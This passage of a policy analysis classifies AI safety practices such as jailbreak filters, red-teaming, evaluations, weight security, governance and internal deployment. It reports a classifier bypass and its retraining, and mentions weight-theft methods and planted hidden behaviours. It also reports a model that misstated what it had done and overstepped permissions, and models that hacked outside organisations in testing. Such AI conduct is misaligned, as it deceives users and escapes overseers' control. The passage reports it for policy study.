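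A regulator that tests only the ordinary version will learn how well its filters work, but not who has access to the other version. The split also shows that filters can vary by customer, so a developer that can relax one for a single workspace could presumably do the same for a region.

### The work behind a filter

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), commits the company to maintaining or improving a list of protections for models that pass its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The list covers most of the practices discussed in this section, and its items fall into different classes.

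| Protection | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier guards at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers | Product attribute | An examiner could attack the service and compare the results with the published ones |
| Exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users | Product attribute of the exempt version | A verified customer can see which blocks are gone |
| Access controls that decide who gets an exemption | Process rule without product effects | Each version behaves the same however carefully the company vets |
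| Red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence | Process rules with product effects | The company uses the findings to retrain the filters |
| Security controls | Process rule without product effects | The answers stay the same |

The fourth row covers red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), bug bounties (paying outsiders to do the same), and threat intelligence (information about who is trying to misuse the models and how). The policy describes all three as ways of "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". Read alone, those words describe a duty to assess, which a company could satisfy by running a bounty without acting on the results.

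Bug bounties, red-teaming and conversation monitoring move into another class when the developer uses their findings. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic said it would regularly update its classifiers with data from its own versions of all three. If another developer's policy has no similar commitment, "assessment duty" is the safer label.

The effect on the product is unusually easy to trace here. Amazon's researchers reported a bypass in June, Anthropic retrained the classifier, and by July the service blocked the technique but also interrupted more of customers' ordinary coding. Bounty reports are meant to lead to product changes in the same way, though Amazon's report did not come through a bounty. Before launch, participants in an external bounty had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber filters in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress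 towards one in a short test. After the June episode, Anthropic opened another programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks and announced a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

A customer can't see any of this. The policy also sets a goal for Anthropic's own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. A customer couldn't tell whether Anthropic had met that goal, even by asking Claude ten thousand questions.

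Only the part of a safeguards programme that customers use is a product, and the usual mistake is to label the whole programme "product" because of it. METR's heading "deployment mitigations" makes this mistake easier because it suggests a single kind of measure. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry adopt "restrictions on model behavior, and/or measures for quickly detecting and acting on" violations of their rules. A developer that chose the second option could rely mostly on monitoring, and its customers might then see few refusals.

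The mistake distorts predictions about which practices will spread. A foreign customer comparing two services may find that both refuse to discuss nerve agents, but won't see that one developer pays people to attack its filter every week while the other stopped at launch. Attackers typically find ways around defences that used to work, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, so the second filter will probably become less effective over time. Market pressure could well spread the filter from one country to another without spreading the practice of paying people to attack it.

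## Model evaluations and published safety reports

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Testers might give the model a virology exam, ask it to break into a practice network, or check whether it tells users the truth about work it has done. Developers usually publish the results in a system card or model card, a document released with the model.

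People who classify safety practices tend to put evaluations on the product side, with refusals and filters, because testers examine the model itself and often measure a product attribute. If testers find that a hosted model answers 3% of requests for nerve agent instructions, a customer who sent enough requests could find the same.

But the 3% is a property of the model, while the testing is something the developer did. If the developer cancelled the test and released the model anyway, it would still answer 3% of those requests, but nobody would know the rate. A duty to test is an assessment duty, and it fails Step 2 because a customer can't tell from the model's answers whether anyone ran the test.

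### The parallel with conformity assessment

Trade law also separates rules from tests of compliance, which it classes as conformity assessment. For example, a rule on how well a car must protect its driver is a technical regulation, while crash-testing a sample car, which doesn't change the cars on sale, is conformity assessment.

The parallel with conformity assessment is imperfect because many AI evaluations have no specified requirements to test against. The OAS (Organization of American States) trade dictionary defines certification as a third party's written assurance that "a product, process or service conforms to specified requirements". No law sets a maximum score on a virology exam, for example, and developers choose their own thresholds. Often no third party is involved either. SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier AI, left out the annual independent audits that an earlier bill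 would have required, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The OAS definition also covers processes, and AI evaluations can too. When a developer hires a team to try to steal its model weights, the team is testing a process rule. Anyone classifying an evaluation therefore has to check what was tested rather than rely on the word "evaluation".

Most cases can be classified by also asking which model version the testers had, whether a bad result changes the release, and whether the buyer sees the result.

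### Did the testers have the version buyers get?

Testers often had good reason not to test a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. A model that declines every question about growing viruses looks ignorant in a test, and the testers don't learn what it would say to someone who got past the refusals.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) that companies can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. It requires signatories to give their evaluation teams the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse requests. The testers must also draw at least as much capability out of the model as a realistic attacker could, for example by retraining it or giving it more computing time.

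METR quotes OpenAI's published finding that versions of models like deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats" before OpenAI added safeguards. This finding does not describe an attribute of the product, because customers received a version with safeguards. It indicates what the safeguards have to block and what capabilities a thief might get by stealing the weights. The gap between the tested model and the product is much smaller for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the refusals out.

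The released model can also differ from the tested one if the developer keeps training it during the evaluation period, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Similarly, outsiders in Anthropic's bounty programme attacked a prototype of its first classifiers rather than the more usable version that followed.

Under the Code, a company must update its report to the regulator if further training, new tools or more computing power after release have materially changed what the model can do. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed model. The company must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. Running the same test on both versions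 gives a rough measure of the safeguards' effect.

In the Code, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. That definition suits a regulator worried about theft and jailbreaks, but it is too broad for classifying safety practices, because a company that says it "evaluated the model" may have tested a version no customer has used. Results for one of Anthropic's two products also may not apply to the other. A cybersecurity score for Mythos applies to what vetted customers receive, but a Fable customer who asks for the same work may get an answer from an older model.

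### Does a bad result change the release?

OpenAI provided an unusually clear example in September 2026. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was expected to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model.

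*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes the test results behind OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but it did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

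A customer could have discovered both faults by using the model, so both concern product attributes. The tests didn't remove either fault, but OpenAI's decision to act on the results changed the product by leaving customers with earlier models that October. OpenAI chose instead to work on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable. Step 3 usually involves guessing about a model that nobody built, but here the model customers would have received without the practice exists.

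A rule that ties a model's release to test results regulates a product attribute if an outsider could check compliance by testing the model. Otherwise, it is a process rule. Suppose a law banned the sale of any model that misleads users about its own actions in more than 1% of trials on a public test. This law would regulate a product attribute because an examiner could run the test on the delivered model, much as an inspector tests a tomato for pesticide.

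Under the Code's release rule, by contrast, a company may proceed only if it has determined that the model's risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself and allowing a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess them again. The rule can change the product, but it is a process rule because nobody can tell from the delivered model whether the company made that determination carefully, or made it at all.

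| Rule | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model for deception before release | Assessment duty | The model is the same after the test |
| Sell no model that misleads users in more than 1% of trials on a public test | Product attribute | An examiner can run the test on the delivered model |
| Release a model only if your own assessment finds its risks acceptable | Process rule with product effects | Only the company's records show the assessment, but the outcome decides what customers get |
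| Publish the test results | Disclosure duty | Customers get the same model either way |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12). The law sets no pass mark for evaluations, so whether a bad result blocks a release depends on what the developer wrote in its framework.

Some developers have weakened their safety commitments over time. When METR compared frameworks in December 2025, Anthropic's still set conditions for halting a release. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that two months later the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits it to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will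 soon have one. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's reasons for the change was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could oblige it to add very costly protections or stop work. Any rule that attaches such obligations to a developer's own test results creates the same incentive, and the heavier the obligations, the less the developer should be trusted to run the tests alone.

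Williams and Freund are less concerned about the change than others are. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its standards if competitors weren't meeting similar ones. They still think dropping the commitment makes releases with unacceptable risks more likely. Breaking a promise to stop would have drawn heavy public scrutiny, and they expect a milder reaction to a report that admits a high risk and defends going ahead. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that a developer will act on bad results from its own tests even close to a launch date, though it is a single case, and Zeff calls such decisions rare.

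### Does the buyer see the result?

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google had released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish a model card for it until some weeks later. Publishing the card earlier would not have changed the model, but users would have had more information for deciding what to trust it with, and outside researchers would have had more to check.

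A published safety report may contain alarming results, so publication alone is not evidence that the model is safer. Anthropic's policy, for example, commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks and explaining whether the benefits justify them. The typical error is to count publication as a safety attribute of the model, as a scorecard does when it adds a point for publishing a system card to a point for refusing to discuss nerve agents. A developer can also test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, so a missing card doesn't prove that nobody ran tests.

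Publication can still make models safer indirectly. A developer that knows it must publish its results may fix a problem it would otherwise have left alone, and supporters of SB 53 expect transparency to reduce serious risks. This probably happens to some extent, depending on who reads the reports and how they respond. The classification leaves out these indirect effects, so it is better to record the likely influence in a note beside the class.

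The classification also depends on where the developer puts the evaluation result. The OAS dictionary describes a certificate of conformity as a document, tag, label or nameplate that the buyer receives on delivery. Most system cards are on the developer's website, and the service works the same for customers who never look there, so a duty to publish one is a disclosure duty. A duty to display the test score inside the chatbot would regulate a product attribute, like other labelling requirements.

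### One model or the whole company

The main kinds of safety report overlap a good deal. Williams and Freund find the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what companies must give regulators under the EU Code and in SB 53's quarterly risk summaries. But some reports cover a single product, while others cover everything a company is running.

| | EU Model Report | SB 53 transparency report | Anthropic Risk Report |
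|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One model, or several whose safeguards make sense only together | One new or substantially modified model | All publicly deployed models and some internal ones |
| Due | Before the model goes on the market, with later updates | Before or at release | Every three to six months |
| Readers | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public | The public, with redactions; at least 200 employees see all of it |
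| Judgement on risk | The company must justify why the risks are acceptable | A large developer summarises its assessments and their results | The company assesses the overall risk and weighs it against the benefits |

SB 53 has the lightest requirements. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Only large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third parties were involved. (The statute separates these two lists, although the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer combines them.) A system card containing the information is enough, so a large developer that already published thorough cards may have had little to add. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones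 made in good faith.

An EU Model Report goes much further and includes all the relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It also lists the topics the model should refuse and describes the company's security measures and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. Having to report all this is a disclosure duty, regardless of how the refusals and security measures themselves are classified.

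Neither regime guarantees a public report for every release. Under SB 53, a large developer's own framework sets out how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. Under the Code, a company publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it need not publish one for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. A release like GPT-4.1 could therefore go without a public report under either regime. The Code also lets a company send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith.

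Anthropic's Risk Reports are the least tied to any product. The company doesn't publish one with each release, though it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Each report covers security, deployment safeguards and the models' own behaviour, and explains noteworthy changes since the previous one. A hospital choosing between two Claude models would learn more from their system cards, while the Risk Report is more useful for judging whether Anthropic as a company is keeping its risks under control.

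That reader mostly has to trust Anthropic's account. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review. Williams and Freund describe the arrangement as Anthropic grading its own homework. The Code is stricter about the tests themselves. It requires independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

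How far a disclosure duty reaches also depends on who can read the disclosure. When a developer publishes a system card to comply with California law, the card is on a public website, where a hospital in Madrid can read it as easily as one in Sacramento. A Model Report goes to the AI Office, so the hospital in Madrid may never see it.

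## Weight security, internal governance and whistleblower rules

Rules on who can copy a model's weights, who approves the company's risk reports, and what happens to an employee who complains are the clearest examples of process rules without product effects. A customer could question a hosted model at length without learning any of these things. However, a few controls described as weight security do not fit this category.

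### What weight security protects, and from whom

Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of its network, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

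Weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so stealing them takes time and may set off an alarm, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it. Most employees who use the model also never have to read the weight file.

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. Almost anyone could afford some of these methods. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer cost $180. The researchers then divided attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each.

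| Level | Attackers a company at this level can probably stop | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, limits on access, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software for anyone working with the weights, approval by more than one person |
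| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND considered SL5 impossible to reach in 2024 and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 controls would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Even an inspector with full access would therefore find a claim of SL4 much harder to assess than a claim of SL2.

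Other researchers have since built on the scale. A 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, sets out requirements for the top level. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the five levels to know-how for improving AI systems, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. At the upper levels, they expect companies to need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work and travel, which researchers would notice every day but customers would not.

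### What developers promise

Developers mostly describe their security by the attackers it should stop. In the policies that METR compared in December 2025, xAI claims protection against "a motivated non-state actor", and Microsoft promises to protect models it rates as high-risk against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for a model that gives significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 for one that has substantially sped up AI development. It recommends SL4 for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt that level together.

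Anthropic makes a similar reservation in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026. The policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. But both references to SL4 are in a column of recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

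Anthropic's own plans, listed in a separate column, are more modest. At the weapons threshold, the company will extend protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use. At the research threshold, it promises to pursue ambitious security research projects and to keep central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems will search for signs of trouble. SL4 appears in a different column and is not an Anthropic commitment.

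Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is not equivalent to RAND's SL3. SL3 covers insider threats, whereas Anthropic amended its standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders.

Under a plan that Anthropic published in October 2024, no employee would have permanent high-level access to the model weights. Anyone who needed access would have to justify the request, confirm it with a hardware key and get approval, and would then receive only temporary, limited permission. The company also planned to use fake weights files as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices.

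Lawmakers have mostly left the choice of controls to developers. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its published framework how it secures unreleased weights, and to comply with that framework. The first requirement is a disclosure duty, and the second is a process rule without product effects. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice commit to adequate cybersecurity for each model throughout its life, which is also a process rule.

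### Same answers, different victims

How well a developer guards a hosted model's weights doesn't affect the answers customers get. Even a theft doesn't change the answers, because the thief copies the weights and the original model keeps running.

If a model's weights are stolen, the developer may lose its lead over competitors, and the public is exposed to whatever the thief does with the model. If the thief used it to attack hospitals, a hospital that had never bought the service would be as exposed as one that had. Smoke from a steelworks likewise reaches the neighbours whether or not they buy steel. Customers therefore have little reason to pay extra for guarded weights. The developer has a commercial reason to guard them, but only up to the value of what it would lose itself, which could be far less than the damage to everyone else.

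Some of the controls on RAND's list do affect the customer, however. Attackers can try to reconstruct a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and studying the answers, so SL3 limits how many requests one account can make. At SL5, every answer must take the same time to produce, because small differences in timing can leak information. A customer could reach the request limit or measure the response times, so rules that require these two controls are product attributes, even though their purpose is to protect the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly over a related control, a cap on how much data may leave any system with access to the weights. Some thought it would barely affect legitimate users, and others thought it would severely harm them. As with "deployment mitigations", each control under "weight security" has to be classified separately.

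For an open-weight model the question hardly arises, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

### Customers' own data

The developer of a hosted model also holds its customers' data, such as patient notes that a hospital pastes into a chatbot. Keeping the notes confidential is part of the service the hospital pays for. A requirement that no other customer can retrieve the notes sets a product attribute, because an examiner could open two accounts, enter invented notes in one, and try to extract them from the other.

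The same controls often protect both the notes and the weights. Cohere's framework, as METR quotes it, describes a single set of core controls for its "models, systems, or sensitive data", including multi-factor login and limits on what each employee can reach. These controls remain process rules even when they protect the notes, because the hospital can't watch the developer's staff log in, just as it can't check that the developer deleted the notes after 30 days.

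Data security and weight security differ most in who suffers when they fail. If a hospital's patient notes leak from its AI supplier, the hospital has to answer to its patients and perhaps a regulator, and it may well change suppliers. Customers press for data security because breaches harm them, and that pressure can spread good practice from one market to another without any law. Weight security benefits somewhat where the controls overlap, but a company could protect customer data very well and still let too many of its researchers copy the weights.

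The most common error in sorting weight security is to classify it as a product attribute because buyers ask about many of the same controls. Large buyers often send a supplier a security questionnaire before they sign a contract. It may include questions about whether staff use multi-factor login, whether outsiders test the company's defences, and who can enter the data centre. The supplier's answers describe many of the controls that guard the weights, which can make it seem that buyers are demanding weight security itself.

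But the buyer is usually asking about its own data, and it needs the questionnaire because questioning the model can't settle the matter. Even if a buyer does care about the weights and writes a clause about them into the contract, that clause is still a process rule.

### Stolen weights run without the filters

Someone who steals a model's weights gets them without the classifiers, account checks and monitoring that surround the hosted model, and can try to train away the model's refusals. METR notes that deployment mitigations work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Magic, a developer of coding models, says in its policy that it puts particular emphasis on security for the same reason.

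Weight security and refusal rules can be classified separately, even though a filter does little good once the weights are stolen. That dependence is a serious argument for treating the two together, because it makes weight security look like part of the filter. But the product boundary depends on what buyers receive, and a thief is not a buyer. After a theft, the hosted model still refuses to explain nerve agents to every customer who asks, so the developer still complies with the refusal rule. The rule does less good because someone else now has a copy that doesn't refuse, but an examiner would classify it exactly as before.

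The class should still carry a note about the dependence. A country that adopted only the product rule could end up with well-filtered services but poorly guarded weights, and its public would be less safe than it would seem from the filters.

How much weak weight security reduces a model's safety depends on the threat. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by ASL-3, it reasoned that the danger from chemical and biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that worked on nearly everything was more likely to cause this than a theft. On that view, filters matter more than weight security. Weight security matters more against a hostile government that wants the model for its own laboratories, because it needs only one copy and has no use for a customer account.

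An intruder might also alter the weights instead of copying them, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour, and customers would then receive a different model. SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they prevent unauthorised modification, as well as transfer. A rule against tampering keeps the model as the developer made it, so it still belongs under "Process rule without product effects", though less clearly than a rule against copying does.

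### Who oversees the rules inside a company

Internal governance determines who at the company is responsible for its safety policy, who checks that person, and what happens when somebody breaks the policy. Anthropic has published its arrangements in unusual detail.

A Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, and receives reports of possible breaches. The officer and the chief executive both approve each Risk Report and send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects some of the directors. If they justify going ahead largely because Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models, they need explicit approval from the board and the Trust. It makes sense to require this additional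 approval because a company under commercial pressure would find that argument the most convenient.

The Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers only in April 2026.

Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It may tell the public about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but does not have to. It promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

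The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who want to report problems at AI companies, pointed out that an earlier version of Anthropic's reporting policy covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct came under policies that Anthropic had not published. In March 2026, the company posted a revised version that adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

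Most of these arrangements are process rules without product effects, but two items on the list belong elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint an officer responsible for the policy | Process rule without product effects | The model is the same whoever holds the post |
| Release a model only with that officer's approval | Process rule with product effects | A refusal leaves customers with an earlier model |
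| Let employees report breaches anonymously | Process rule without product effects | Customers can't see the channel, and it doesn't alter the model |
| Commission a yearly outside review of compliance | Assessment duty | The reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures |

The yearly review covers only procedure, so a reviewer could find that Anthropic had followed every step and still think the resulting decisions were bad.

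Governance can reveal failures that no customer could discover from Claude's answers. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that neither lapse had made its models much less safe.

### Whistleblower protection under SB 53

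Anthropic's promises to its employees are voluntary, and the company can rewrite them. California's SB 53 made some of the same commitments compulsory for every frontier developer from January 2026. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed SB 53 among the state's current laws in mid-November.

The strongest protections go to "covered employees", defined in section 1107 of the Labor Code (as reproduced by FindLaw) as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This almost certainly includes someone who tests models for biological dangers and excludes a sales manager, but it is less clear whether it includes an engineer who trains models and happens to notice a problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the law for relying on an unclearly defined group of employees and for not protecting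 outside firms that evaluate models. An earlier draft covered contractors, but the bill was changed to remove them, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law reserves that term for certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
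- The developer has broken SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency and incident reports.

The second ground matters for weight security because the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A large developer must also comply with its own published framework, so an employee who sees the developer ignoring the security practices described there can report that as a breach of the law before any theft occurs.

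Section 1107.1 protects reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and update each person who files one monthly. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in a report.

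An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that their report probably contributed to it. The developer then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. California's general whistleblower law, which applies to reports of lawbreaking, still protects employees outside the covered group. It would protect them if they reported a false statement in a framework, but might not if they reported a danger that broke no rule.

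SB 53's whistleblower rules are process rules without product effects. They protect employees who choose to report a substantial danger. They are not a disclosure duty because, as LawAI points out, the law does not require the company to report that danger to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

### The European Union and the US Congress

European protection covers more people. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former employees, whether or not their job involves safety. They can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority, and the EU's AI Office runs an online channel for confidential reports. They can go public in narrower circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act or the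 danger is imminent. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so the details vary.

The directive is narrower than California's law in one way. It protects reports of breaches of EU law, while a covered employee in California can also report a grave danger that breaks no rule.

The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover reports of AI security vulnerabilities as well as violations. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers could report concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. Grassley argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI companies' alleged use of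 restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourages people from speaking up. Twenty-two groups signed a letter supporting the bill. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it in the committee that received it the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

### Whistleblowers and the credibility of product claims

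There is a good argument that governance and whistleblower rules concern the product, because most of what a hospital knows about a model's safety comes from the developer. The hospital could in principle send the model ten thousand dangerous questions, but in practice it reads the system card. A developer that exaggerates in the card takes a bigger risk if any of the people who ran the tests can report it without losing their jobs. So a hospital choosing between two developers with equally reassuring cards has reason to prefer the one that gives its employees this protection. For a buyer that can't run the tests itself, the protection may matter more than an extra percentage point on a refusal score.

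Whistleblower protection is valuable, but as a source of evidence about the product rather than one of its attributes. It gives a hospital better grounds for believing a model's system card, much as a full service history gives a buyer better grounds for trusting a used car.

A whistleblower's report can also lead to a change in the model, for example by forcing the developer to repair a filter it knew was broken. Step 3 leaves out this effect because it is indirect.

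SB 53 supplies fairly thin evidence. Its special whistleblower protections cover only some employees and concern catastrophic risks, which are a small part of what a hospital wants to know about a chatbot. Outside checks could supply more. For example, an auditor embedded in an AI company could tell a hospital whether to believe the system card. Moses reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked California's agencies for recommendations on embedded auditors and on mandatory independent verification.

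## Controls on models used inside the company

An auditor embedded in an AI company could also monitor how its staff use models internally, which customers don't see. Staff often have a model long before the public does, and some models never go on sale. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a commentary on EU law, that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites a May 2026 METR estimate that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

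Rules about models used inside the company can be hard to classify. A model without buyers isn't a product, but the company may be selling the same weights at the same time, and its staff are also users in a sense. This has become a legal question. In late 2026 the EU was considering whether a law built around products applies to models that hacked outside organisations while their developers were testing them.

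### How the internal version differs

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) distinguish internal deployment from development because a deployed system is already doing useful work. They find that the internal version differs from the one the company sells in its settings, its permissions and what outsiders can learn about it.

A model sold to customers usually comes with trained refusals, content filters and restrictions on use. The company can relax these for its own staff because it knows who they are and controls the environment they work in. Some staff use helpful-only versions, which comply with any request, because refusals would interfere with much of their research.

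Permissions can differ even more, so two copies of the same weights can carry quite different risks. A customer's chatbot can't run code on the developer's servers, but an internal research model may be able to read the company's private code, edit experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees may also be able to rewrite its standing instructions, so one of them could cause it to act harmfully, deliberately or by writing a bad prompt.

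Outsiders learn about a sold model from customer complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' comparisons with their own models. None of these exist for an internal model, so regulators know only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

An internal model's version and deployment date are also harder to identify. Customers want stable versions, but a company can retrain its internal model on its own code every day and split it into variants for different jobs. Staff may try a model in January and depend on it by March, with no clear date of deployment.

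### Sorting the controls

Developers can limit which employees may use each version of a model, and which computers and files the model can reach. They can log what staff ask for and what the model does, and have people or other AI systems monitor those logs for misuse by staff or unexpected behaviour by the model. They can also adopt an internal usage policy that sets out what staff may use the model for, including whether it may change important code without a person's approval.

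Anthropic's planned central logs, under a goal it calls "eyes on everything", combine logging with monitoring. Anyone classifying these practices should still list the two controls separately, because a company can log every session without reviewing any of them.

If the model has no outside buyer, all these controls are process rules without product effects. In Step 2, the examiner gets only what the buyer gets, which is nothing, and in Step 3 there is no delivered model to compare. This applies even to a rule that sounds like a product rule, such as "the internal version must refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent", because only staff will encounter the refusal.

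One could object that staff are users, because a researcher who opens the internal chat window receives answers as a customer does and could test whether the model refuses a request. If the product is defined to include the model staff receive through that window, refusal becomes a product attribute. Monitoring would still be a process rule, because most staff can't tell from the model whether anyone reads the logs.

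A boundary that includes staff is coherent, but it is the wrong one for predicting which rules will spread. Workers in a steelworks can see whether the furnace has a filter, but the filter rule is still a process rule. Foreign customers and customs officers can't see the furnace, and they are no better able to check a model that AI researchers use at work. The boundary should therefore include only outside recipients unless there is a particular reason to include staff, and anyone who includes them should say so.

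When the company also sells the weights its staff use, customers and staff have different versions, and a refusal rule can be a product attribute of the customer version and a process rule for the staff version. A rule that bars staff from using a version with fewer safeguards than customers get is a process rule without product effects, because customers see only their own version.

### One model at three stages

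Suppose a developer finishes a model in January for its own engineers and has no plans to sell it. In April it decides to release the model. In July the model goes on sale as a hosted service with filters, and the engineers keep a version with fewer refusals. Here are four rules that might apply throughout:

| Rule | January: internal only | April: internal before release | July: internal alongside release |
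|---|---|---|---|
| The model must refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent | Process rule without product effects | Process rule with product effects | Product attribute of the sold version; process rule without product effects for the staff version |
| Only approved staff may use the internal version | Process rule without product effects | Process rule without product effects | Process rule without product effects |
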